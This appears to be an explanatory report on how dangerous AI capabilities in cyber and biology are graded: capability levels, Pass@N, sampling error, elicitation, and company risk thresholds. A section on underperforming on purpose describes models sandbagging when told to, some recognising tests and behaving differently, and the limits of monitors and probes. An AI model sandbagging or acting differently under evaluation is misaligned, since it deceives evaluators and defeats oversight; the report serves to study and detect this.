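Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried to give reasoning its own level in *SciKnowEval*. They sorted 70,203 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science into five "progressive levels", which they took from the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian classic.

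| Level | Ability | Example from biology | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory | Answer questions about the research literature | 56% |
| 2 | Comprehension | Identify links between genes and diseases | 18% |
| 3 | Reasoning | Predict whether a protein will dissolve | 12% |
| 4 | Discernment | Judge whether a protein is toxic, or refuse a harmful request | 7% |
| 5 | Application | Design a protocol or a protein | 6% |

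The levels describe different kinds of work, and a higher one isn't necessarily harder. Remembering an obscure fact about a protein (level 1) may be harder than doing a short calculation (level 3). The sorting is also uncertain, because Feng and colleagues reused questions from older tests and had a language model assign a level when none was clear. Many level 3 questions come from existing scientific datasets, which a model may have seen in training.

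Level 4 doesn't belong on a scale of ability, because it includes refusing dangerous questions. A model that knows how to make a virus and explains it on request gets a lower mark than one that refuses, even though the first is more worrying to someone assessing dangerous capabilities.

Shanghai AI Laboratory used only two sets of questions from SciKnowEval's biology section, both from level 4. One measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, and the other is the toxicity test in the table of thinking modes. Because the laboratory used no level 3 questions, its results don't show how high a model can reach on the five-level scale. It describes the toxicity test as a measure of domain knowledge in one place and of reasoning in another. The same 510 questions are therefore labelled as discernment, knowledge and reasoning.

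### Why reasoning is the hardest to isolate

An assessor can test knowledge with short questions that require little reasoning and no agency. To test agency, they can supply the necessary facts and see whether the model completes the task. Reasoning is harder to isolate because a model has to reason about something. It will fail without the relevant facts, however well it reasons, but it may not need to reason at all if it knows too much.

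Supplying all the facts in the question would help with the first problem. The second is worse, because outside assessors rarely know what a model has seen in training, and a new test question may stop being new once somebody publishes the solution. A reasoning grade may therefore be too high in ways the assessor cannot check. Changing the details of a question and testing the model again would at least show whether it depends on a remembered answer.

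### General abilities as warning signs

Irregular avoids part of the difficulty by leaving planning, agentic reasoning and general coding out of its list of cybersecurity skills. It concedes that coding ability probably goes along with skill in cybersecurity, but argues that once assessors include one related ability, they have no clear place to stop and might end up grading a model's English. It also argues that its tests already exercise these abilities indirectly and that other evaluators give them enough attention. It still monitors planning during its tests.

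Microsoft instead treats general abilities as early signs of danger. It tests its most advanced models on six of them:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long documents
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

The tests take place during and after a model's initial training, after its later training and before release, and then at least every six months. A model that performs at the frontier on these tests then undergoes a deeper assessment of specific dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

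Irregular and Microsoft disagree less than it appears, because they want the tests for different purposes. Irregular wants to know how good a model is at hacking. If planning counted towards every cyber skill, a model that planned badly would get low grades for all of them, and nobody could tell what it knew. Microsoft wants to find the models that deserve a closer look, and general tests can give a warning before anyone has built a test for a particular danger.

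Both approaches leave things out. A model with strong cyber skills may be held back only by poor planning, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's models seem to have been in 2025. A successor that plans better could then be much more dangerous with almost the same cyber grades. Anyone who uses Irregular's list therefore also needs a separate grade for agency.

Microsoft's method could miss a model with narrow but hazardous expertise. Qwen-2.5-7b, a small model, scored 73.5 percent on WMDP's biology questions, 13 points above the human experts, but only 6.7 percent on both GAIA and a mathematics competition. General tests would probably not flag it. That may be the right result for a model that knows a lot and can do little, but it would be a bad mistake for a model trained specifically to design viruses. Microsoft repeats its tests when further training uses more than a third of the computing power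 used to train the original model, and a developer could add a narrow skill with far less.

Microsoft regards general tests as the most useful early sign of dangerous abilities currently available, and intends to replace them with more direct tests as those improve. It would do better to keep both. Direct tests can detect a model that is highly capable in only one narrow area, but they cover only dangers somebody has already thought of.

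## Turning test results into a level

Any direct test of a dangerous ability leaves the assessor with a list of successes and failures, and somebody has to decide which level they add up to. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a simple method:

1. Run the model several times on each task, and work out what percentage of attempts succeed at each level of difficulty.
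2. Plot these percentages against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100 percent, drops in the middle and ends near zero.
3. Choose a cut-off in advance, such as 10 percent.
4. Find the difficulty at which the curve crosses the cut-off. This is the model's capability level.

Irregular concedes that a single number loses much of the information in the curve, but decision-makers often need one. Choosing the cut-off before seeing the curve matters because an assessor who chooses it afterwards can often get whichever level they prefer.

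### A worked example

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The model is long out of date, but the paper has enough detail to try out the method.

Experts sorted the challenges into four levels. "Strawman" challenges only test whether the model can follow simple instructions. Easy challenges involve a common type of flaw, and a practitioner with limited experience should be able to solve them. Medium challenges take several steps, and hard ones can be difficult even for experienced practitioners.

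The paper's introduction gives the number of challenges the model solved as 11, but the results section gives it as 12. The paper's list of solved challenges matches the introduction, so 11 is probably right. The list also shows how often the model succeeded at each challenge. The last column below uses those figures to estimate the success rate per attempt, counting every unlisted challenge as zero.

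| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved at least once (introduction) | Solved at least once (results section) | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 | 2 | 2 | Not listed |
| Easy | 8 | 4 (50%) | 6 (75%) | 22% |
| Medium | 28 | 4 (14%) | 4 (14%) | 3% |
| Hard | 12 | 1 (8%) | 0 | 1% |

The same test can put the model at any of three levels, depending on what the assessor counts and which cut-off they use. If the assessor counts challenges solved at least once, the model is "medium" with a 10 percent cut-off and "easy" with a 50 percent one. Both counts of solved challenges give these grades, although the introduction's count only just reaches 50 percent. If the assessor counts successful attempts, as Irregular's method requires, the model is "easy" at 10 percent and below "easy" at 50 percent.

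Rodriguez and colleagues write that the model could solve half of the easy tasks "consistently", but it solved those four tasks in only 40 to 50 percent of attempts.

The curve can also cross the cut-off at a point between two levels. A straight line through the introduction's figures for medium and hard crosses 10 percent about seven-tenths of the way from medium to hard. With the results section's figures, it crosses at three-tenths. Neither fraction means much, because nobody knows how far apart "medium" and "hard" are. Reporting the highest level at which the model meets the cut-off is safer.

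### Where to put the cut-off

Many researchers who measure ability use a 50 percent chance of success to set the level. For example, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) grades test questions from 0 to 5 on how much of a given ability they demand, fits a logistic curve to a model's results, and takes the model's level to be the demand at which it has a 50 percent chance of success.

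There is a good statistical reason for this choice. A logistic curve is steepest at 50 percent, so an error in the measured success rate moves the crossing point least there. The slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. That product is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 10 percent, so an error of a few points moves the 10 percent crossing almost three times as far. (Sampling error is itself smaller at 10 percent, which makes up for part of the difference.)

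A 50 percent cut-off can miss a real danger, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten can still be dangerous if a threat actor can try many times. The right cut-off therefore depends on how many attempts the threat actor can make. So does the interpretation of Pass@N, the probability of at least one success in N attempts.

### Pass@N

Pass@N is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. US AISI and UK AISI use it because a user can often check quickly whether the model has succeeded, and run it again if it hasn't.

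Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on any one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails all N of them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.2 and N = 10, this gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Even low success rates grow quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
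|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The formula applies to one task at a time and gives badly wrong results if an assessor enters an average over many tasks. OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 34.5 percent of its attempts on Cybench, from which the formula would give a Pass@10 of more than 98 percent. The true figure was 45 percent. According to US AISI and UK AISI, o1 solved at least 12 of the 40 tasks on every attempt and never solved 22, so retrying made a difference on at most six.

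Ten failures don't prove that a task is beyond the model. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about one time in nine.

### How many attempts could an attacker make?

Evaluators usually choose N, the number of attempts, for convenience, whereas an attacker's N depends on the resources each attempt takes, whether they can recognise a success, and what happens when they fail.

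Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168. At that price, $10,000 would buy 59 attempts, and a model that succeeded in 5 percent of attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

A failed attack on a real network may set off an alarm, and the defenders may then block the way in. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer doesn't risk detection and can try as often as their budget allows. An assessor might reasonably use Pass@100 for finding flaws and Pass@1 for moving through a defended network, even with the same model and the same attacker.

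In biology, N also depends on the user's expertise. A novice might need weeks in a laboratory to test each of ten protocols, so Pass@10 exaggerates the danger for novices. A virologist who can rule out most of the protocols on paper effectively gets more attempts.

An assessor who has settled on a number of attempts, N, can also use it to set the cut-off. For the attacker to have an even chance of at least one success, the success rate per attempt has to be 1 − 0.5^(1/N), which is 50 percent for one attempt, 6.7 percent for ten and 1.1 percent for 60. Irregular's example of 10 percent corresponds to an attacker who can try about seven times. This method is a simplification, because the success rate at a level is an average over tasks, but it gives a reason for choosing one cut-off over another.

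*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looks for the same link between tests and attackers when it scores company policies. It gives one policy 75 percent on this point for a commitment to match elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in its threat models. The policy loses marks partly because it doesn't specify those resources.

### Sampling error

AISI calculates the success rate for each task (0.3 if three of ten attempts succeed). Its standard error is the standard deviation of these rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If there are only a few tasks, running each one 100 times instead of ten would therefore do little to reduce the error, and an assessor needs to add tasks instead.

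The method falsely implies certainty when a model fails every challenge. If the success rate is zero on all 12 hard challenges, the rates don't vary, so the standard error is also zero and the result would be "0 percent, plus or minus 0".

A better way to handle this case is to calculate the highest success rate compatible with the result. If the model could solve a share p of all possible hard challenges, it would fail all 12 randomly chosen ones with probability (1 − p)¹², which falls to 5 percent when p is about 22 percent. The results section of Rodriguez and colleagues' paper reports zero successes out of 12, so the true rate could be as high as 22 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound). The introduction reports one success out of 12, which raises the bound to 34 percent. With a 10 percent cut-off, neither result rules out that the model belongs at "hard". Ruling that out would require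 the model to fail at least 29 hard challenges in a row.

The "medium" grade is also uncertain. Four successes out of 28 give a 90 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 30 percent, so the true rate could be below the cut-off.

These calculations overstate the evidence because they treat the challenges as independent. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that 18 of the 50 are variants of the other 32. Apart from the strawman challenges, the model solved nine, and six of those involve searching or encrypting a large file system without detection. These six span three levels of difficulty and include the only hard challenge it solved, so being good at this one kind of task would make the model look good at all three levels.

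*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one remedy. For the paper, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia varied prompts and tools while testing two open-source models on cybersecurity tasks. They analysed the results with hierarchical Bayesian models, statistical models that can estimate the effects of the task, the AI model and the test settings together. An analyst can specify in the statistical model which tasks belong together, so that six versions of one task no longer count as six independent successes.

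Most published levels come without a range. Grading Gemini "medium, though easy or hard is possible" would be clumsy, but more honest than grading it "medium".

### One grade from several areas

Assessors may still need one overall grade for a model that has a different level in each area of a field. There are several ways to produce that grade, and they can give different results.

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved some apprentice-level tasks (level 2) in finding flaws, exploiting them and working with operating systems, but only non-expert tasks (level 1) in network operations, attack planning and attack execution. Its highest level was therefore 2 and its lowest was 1. The average over these six areas is 1.5, which is not one of the levels.

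Taking the highest level is the most cautious rule. If a model is an expert at even one dangerous thing, someone may be able to use it for that, and a high overall grade ensures that people look into it. But a single area graded too high by luck can raise the overall grade. Suppose each area has a 10 percent chance of this error. With nine areas, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 percent, though it would be lower if the areas shared tasks, as UK AISI's do. An assessor who tests more areas will therefore tend to report higher grades, even for the same model.

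Using the lowest level as the overall grade makes sense if an attack needs every skill and the model has to do everything alone. An attacker who can't get into a network gains nothing from being able to hide in one. But people can often supply what the model lacks, or buy it from someone else, so the lowest level will usually make a model look safer than it is. It also depends heavily on which areas the assessor tests. UK AISI did not assess o1 on social engineering, malicious code or critical infrastructure, and a single low result in one of those would have lowered the overall grade.

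Averaging is the worst choice. Besides the problem with averaging ordinal levels, it lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, but in an attack, excellent reconnaissance can't make up for a failure to break in.

The fullest answer is a profile with a level for every area. Rodriguez and colleagues report that Gemini solved 40 percent of challenges in operational security, 30 percent in malware development, 11 percent in reconnaissance and 6 percent in exploiting vulnerabilities. Anyone reading those four figures can see that the model was better at staying hidden than at breaking in. The simple average, 22 percent, hides this completely. (The challenges in each area also differed in difficulty, so the figures are not quite comparable.)

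A profile is harder to act on than a single grade, but assessors can reach a decision by checking whether it meets the minimum levels that a particular attack requires. Until they have done that, they can reasonably treat the highest level in the profile as a warning. It shouldn't be the final assessment, because it gives too little information about what the model could be used for.

### Weak elicitation

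A level describes a model together with the software around it, so better software can raise the level. AISI spent two weeks improving one agent's tools, instructions and structure, and the agent's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with the same underlying model. If the cut-off for passing a level is 10 percent, a gain of that size could take a model from almost complete failure to a pass.

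The better scaffold was also cheaper. It reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens the old one needed, so an attacker could make nearly eight attempts with it for what one attempt cost with the old scaffold.

Software engineering shows a similar effect. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, by almost 40 percent over the best model in a basic scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, perhaps because models now need less help or because the benchmark has become too easy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by the research group Epoch in which a better scaffold improved results on the same benchmark by up to 20 percent.

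Many failures have little to do with the skill the assessor wants to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent tests. In one test, the instructions required the model to abstain in some cases, while the scaffold required it to return as much as possible. A model that fails such a test may have been confused by the conflicting instructions, in which case a low level would be misleading.

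Limits on the length of an attempt also affect the result. Gemini could run only 30 commands per challenge. US AISI and UK AISI allowed o1 100 messages, and it was still solving new tasks late in that range, after other models had levelled off. With a limit of 30 messages, o1 would have looked weaker and more like the other models.

Assessors can find some of these problems by reading the logs. In their joint exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia checked transcripts for badly formed tool calls, implausible approaches and models that declared a task impossible and gave up. Fixing a broken tool and rerunning the test is a minor inconvenience compared with releasing a model because of a false result.

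Reading logs can't show what a model could do with a scaffold that nobody has built yet. AISI says it may underestimate the ceiling of a model's abilities, because it often can't train models further, doesn't give them as much computing power as possible, and doesn't always build a special scaffold. US AISI and UK AISI note that their error bars leave out any change that a different agent design would make. A level from a short test is therefore best read as a minimum.

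Strong elicitation exaggerates the danger from a novice working alone, who couldn't spend two weeks improving an agent. But scaffolds are software, and a novice can download a good one once someone has published it. An assessor who wants a lower level for weaker actors should have to show that those actors couldn't get better tools.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. This would be more worrying than a poor scaffold, because the model might do better once in use.

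AISI confirmed that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could deliberately underperform in subtle ways when told to. There is much less evidence that models do this unprompted. The institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests and found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models identified that they were being tested and behaved differently.

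This is somewhat reassuring about models released up to October 2025, but the monitor reads what a model writes, including its step-by-step reasoning, and a model might not write down its intention. AISI also tried probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read the text became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods did worse when AISI used a larger model and a more complex task with tools.

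Models make more unintentional mistakes on difficult tasks, and a monitor may confuse these with deliberate ones. This matters because results on difficult tasks determine whether a model gets a high level.

A curve that shows a model failing easy tasks while solving hard ones is suspicious, but sandbagging may not produce this pattern. AISI found that sandbagging was harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones. Such a model could produce an ordinary curve that crosses the cut-off one level too early.

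A better check is to compare performance on dangerous tasks with performance on harmless ones that need similar skills. Models told to sandbag can still do well on harmless tasks, so a large gap would be a warning sign, though not proof, because refusals or missing training data could also cause it.

### Memorised answers and tests that are too easy

Weak elicitation and sandbagging make a level too low, while contamination (tasks or solutions the model saw in training) makes it too high. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by using private challenges built from basic security principles rather than modeled on those in public competitions.

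Even a private challenge can test material that the model saw in training. The medium challenge that Gemini solved most often, in 66 percent of attempts, was private but involved a "1-day", a flaw that is already public. The model could have read about the flaw in training, in which case its success was partly recall. That recall would still help an attacker, since many real systems still contain publicly known flaws. Contamination is a problem mainly when the assessor wants to know how the model would do against something new.

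If a model beats the cut-off at every level, the test is saturated. The curve never crosses the cut-off, so the assessor can say only that the model's level is at least that of the hardest tasks.

Raising the cut-off can separate the models again for a while, without any new tasks. Two models that both score above 10 percent at expert level may still differ in whether they reach 80 percent. The assessor then learns which model is more reliable at expert work, but needs harder tests to find out whether either could do something harder.

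### When people and models find different things hard

The method depends on putting the tasks in the right order. Experts usually order them by how difficult a person would find them, but the order of difficulty may be different for a model.

Gemini scored 66 percent on that medium challenge but no higher than 50 percent on any of the easy ones. o1's results on Cybench are similarly surprising. It always solved one task that had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes, but it solved two nine-minute tasks in only 40 and 30 percent of attempts.

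Rodriguez and colleagues give a plausible reason. Gemini often got small details of commands wrong, and a long series of exact commands gives it many chances to make such mistakes. The evasion challenges needed fewer commands, which may be why it did so well at them. A mistyped option would rarely stop a human professional, who would look up the correct one and try again.

If the order is wrong for the model, the curve may rise as well as fall and may cross the cut-off more than once. A cautious assessor would use the highest crossing and also report the results for the lower levels.

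Assessors could instead work out difficulty from results. In item response theory, the standard approach in educational testing, a common formula for the chance of answering a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When θ equals b, that chance is 50 percent. Researchers estimate b from the answers of many people or models.

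*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) contrasts this with its own approach, which grades questions with written rubrics and then converts the grades into an estimated success rate for the world's population. Rubrics work for questions that nobody has answered yet, but the estimate is only as good as the rubric.

Estimating the difficulty of dangerous-capability tasks from models' results would order the tasks by how hard they are for models, but the order would no longer be tied to human skill. It would be better to keep the human levels as labels and use models' results to find tasks assigned to the wrong level.

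Some misplaced tasks will need more than one ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* therefore grades each question separately on every ability it requires. To find a model's level in one ability, it assumes that the question's demands on the other abilities are lower. For example, it plots the share of 16,108 questions that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered correctly against how much knowledge of natural science the questions required.

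The same idea would help with agents. If a task needs little knowledge of networks but 40 exact commands in a row, a failure should count mostly against the model's agency. But cyber tests rarely have close to 16,000 tasks. UK AISI's comparison set has eight expert-level tasks, so dividing them by ability would leave one or two in each group, and the sampling error would be too large for the finer grades to be informative.

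## How levels are tied to harm in threat models, company frameworks and law

An assessor who has graded a model's abilities still has to decide which grades would make it dangerous, and that depends on the threat model. For example, practitioner-level skill at finding software flaws may be enough to break into a small firm but far too little to break into a central bank.

Irregular points out that attackers can usually carry out a threat in several ways, each of which needs a different combination of abilities. The minimum levels for one combination make up a requirement set, and a model poses the risk if it meets every requirement in any one set. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks without human help. A model that can only write deceptive emails is irrelevant to this threat, but if it also knows the basics of exploiting flaws and moving between machines,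 it is much more worrying.

### Two ways to attack the same company

Suppose the threat is that someone encrypts a medium-sized company's files and demands a ransom. The company is slow to install security updates, so attackers can get in through flaws that are already public. An assessor might write two requirement sets (the levels here are invented):

| Method | Domain knowledge needed | Agency needed | Human operator |
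|---|---|---|---|
| The model attacks alone | Apprentice | Completes the whole attack without help | Anyone who can name a target |
| The model advises a person | Expert | Answers one question at a time | Someone with a few years' experience in security |

A model that attacks alone needs only modest knowledge, because the flaws it exploits are public and it can keep trying. When a model advises a person, that person runs the commands, notices failures and decides what to do next, so the model only has to supply specialist knowledge, such as how an unusual backup system works.

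A hypothetical Model A has apprentice-level knowledge and can complete a long attack, so it can attack alone. Model B has expert knowledge but loses track after a few steps, so it is dangerous only with a skilled operator. Model C has practitioner-level knowledge and gets halfway through an attack before it needs help. C knows more than A and has more agency than B, but it meets neither the conditions for attacking alone nor those for helping a skilled operator. An assessor who merged knowledge and agency into one grade might well give all three models the same grade.

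Model C could still be dangerous if an experienced attacker took over whenever it got stuck and finished the attack. In that case, the assessor has left out a requirement set.

The sets also depend on the target. If the company installs its updates, a model attacking alone has to find new flaws, which may take expert knowledge. Model A then no longer poses this threat, although its abilities have not changed.

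### Putting a number on the harm

Requirement sets give a yes-or-no answer. Anterola and colleagues try to estimate the amount of harm. For each method of attack, they calculate:

Expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the results of the calculation with and without AI.

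An attack with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success, P, is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If an attacker can enter a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances for the two methods.

Suppose deception works 30 percent of the time and exploitation 20 percent. An attacker who tries both gets in 44 percent of the time. If they then have an even chance of taking over the rest of the network, the whole attack succeeds 22 percent of the time. A model that doubles the success rate of exploitation to 40 percent raises the overall figure to 29 percent, an increase of only about a third.

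Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be above 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Two models with the same capability level can therefore have very different expected harms.

The method is more convincing than the numbers, which Anterola and colleagues describe as illustrative. They think the evidence on biological attacks is too limited to support a numerical threshold.

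*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, attempts to estimate how much AI could increase the risk of a biological attack. It supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that a study of the operational side of an attack also finds a significant effect. The yearly probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, which the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

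For the increase of half a percentage point to cause those deaths, the average epidemic would have to kill about two million people. If it killed 200,000 on average, the same test result would imply 1,000 expected deaths a year. A capability test can help estimate the 10 percentage points, but not how deadly an epidemic would be or how many people would want to start one.

### What companies have written down

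Most company thresholds don't use such calculations. Many specify how skilled the user is to begin with and what the model must enable that user to do. Others specify only the outcome, usually because the model would do the work itself.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, finds both kinds of threshold in its members' cyber policies and calls them "non-expert uplift" and "autonomous cyberattack" thresholds. In biology, it reports that companies have converged on non-expert uplift. The two cyber thresholds are close to the two requirement sets in the ransomware example, except that the companies worry about a less skilled user.

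The table condenses the main cyber thresholds of five companies, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for biology and chemistry.

| Company and date of wording | Threshold | Starting point | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | "Novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creates a known threat |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert | Develops a new and highly dangerous threat |
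| OpenAI, April 2025 | High, cyber | Not stated | The model automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical, cyber | At most, someone who sets a high-level goal | The model develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
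| Anthropic, April 2026 | CB-1 | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Makes a known type of chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | CB-2 | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Makes a new type of chemical or biological weapon |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Carries out high-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" |
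| Microsoft, February 2025 | High, cyber | Low-to-medium-skilled actor | Carries out highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Critical, cyber | Low-skilled actor, or a well-resourced expert | The low-skilled actor exploits major flaws, or the expert develops new strategies against hardened targets |
| Meta, April 2026 | Cyber | Not stated | The model finds, for much less time or money, what would take expert teams a month or more |
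| Amazon, February 2025 | Cyber | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks | Discovers valuable new flaws and automates their exploitation |

OpenAI's two cyber thresholds and Microsoft's Critical threshold work like requirement sets, because each joins alternatives with "or". For example, OpenAI's High threshold applies to a model that is excellent at finding and exploiting flaws, even if it can't carry out a whole attack.

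Anthropic is missing from the cyber rows. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic described dangerous cyber abilities in an earlier version of its policy but acknowledged that the exact threshold was unclear. It dropped the category in the February 2026 version. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but it has not committed in advance to strengthen safeguards in response to any particular result.

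This comparison will soon be out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI was still using the labels "High" and "Critical".

### One graduate, several labels

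Suppose someone with a bachelor's degree in chemistry wants to make a chemical weapon. OpenAI would call this person a novice, and Microsoft would call them medium-skilled, a group it illustrates with people who have a STEM education. Anthropic would say they had a basic technical background. Amazon's threshold for these weapons refers to "a non-subject matter expert", which may or may not include a chemistry graduate. If two companies report that their models don't give novices meaningful help, they may have tested people with very different training.

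The term "expert" is no clearer. For biology and chemistry, Microsoft defines an expert as someone with PhD-level education in a related field, but it uses the word in its cyber threshold without defining it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't define it.

"Well-resourced" is an even vaguer term. Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use it, but none of them gives a budget or team size in the passages that Zhang collected. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns "low to medium resourced actors", which could mean actors with a few thousand dollars or a few million.

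The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies must judge for themselves what counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. It adds that there is little agreement on which security practices make a target well protected, so "hardened" has no fixed meaning either.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 company frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a way to measure them.

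SaferAI concedes that some flexibility may be sensible while the science is uncertain. A company that committed to a particular test score could find a year later that the test was too easy. But this is a poor reason for leaving the user undefined, because a company could say that "well-resourced" means ten people and a million dollars without promising to use any particular test.

A definition would also help test designers. Zhang asks whether Pass@5 or Pass@100 better reflects an attacker's time and money, but nobody can answer that unless the policy says how much of each the attacker has.

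### Uplift compared with what?

Any threshold based on uplift also needs a baseline, which is the help a user could get without the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or tools", which change every month.

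Suppose a free open-weight model can already guide a user through a dangerous procedure, and a company builds a new model that is only slightly better. The new model counts as a large uplift under OpenAI's baseline, because nothing like it existed in 2021, but it may count as almost no uplift under Amazon's.

Amazon's moving baseline is reasonable in that withholding a model protects few people if the dangerous help it offers is already free to download. But developers could then raise the danger in small steps, each releasing a model slightly better than the last, without any model reaching the threshold. A fixed baseline would show this total increase, while a moving one shows how much a single release would add, so companies would do better to report both comparisons.

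OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no baseline and depend only on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, which also requires additional expected harm.

### A grid of actors and uplift

Most policies consider one or two kinds of user. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a more detailed scheme for biological misuse that matches different actors to the uplift each could expect. According to Zhang, the scheme separates individuals from groups and grades both on their abilities in AI research, training large models, customising existing models and biological research.

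Three of those four abilities concern AI, and companies hardly mention such abilities when they describe a user in their thresholds. These abilities matter because a person who can customise a model may be able to remove its refusals or train it on specialist data, so two people with the same biology degree could get very different help from the same open-weight model. The difference should be smaller for a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

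Even if each of the four abilities had only two grades, a full grid would contain 16 kinds of individual and 16 kinds of group. An assessor can't run human trials for all 32, so experts would have to estimate most of the entries. The grid would still show which actors the assessor had studied and which they had only guessed about, whereas a single "novice uplift" result omits most actors.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks' treatment of cybersecurity generally focuses on low-skilled users and includes little about skilled, well-funded attackers, who may gain less from a model but could do the greatest harm. It also asks how to count small gains spread over many people. A model that helps 10,000 novices a little might overwhelm defenders even if it enables none of them to carry out a major attack.

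### Reaching a threshold and ruling it out

An assessor needs only one convincing demonstration to show that a model has reached a threshold. If Model A completes the ransomware attack by itself under realistic conditions, the assessor doesn't also have to test it as an adviser.

Ruling out a threshold is much harder. The assessor has to find at least one unmet requirement in every set and be confident that no set is missing from the list. Each failure also has to reflect the model's real limits. A better scaffold or more attempts might turn a failure into a success, but neither can undo a success the assessor has already seen. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

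Many test results neither show that a model has reached a threshold nor rule it out. Suppose an assessor decides in advance that a score below 50 percent rules it out and a score above 80 percent shows that the model has reached it. A score of 65 percent is then inconclusive, and reporting the model as "below the threshold" would wrongly treat that score as evidence of safety.

In February 2026, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

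Anthropic did not say that Opus 4.6 could give such help, but when a model does well on every available test, assessors have little evidence for ruling anything out. Help to state programmes is particularly hard to test because they already employ experts. A realistic trial would need to recruit experts too, and it might have to run for months before it showed whether the model made a difference.

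A developer therefore has to decide how likely a dangerous capability must be before it adds safeguards. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected. If the safeguards work, they are worth adding when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If L is 20 times C, this is true whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. So a developer that cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold can have good enough reason to act, even if it thinks the model is probably below it.

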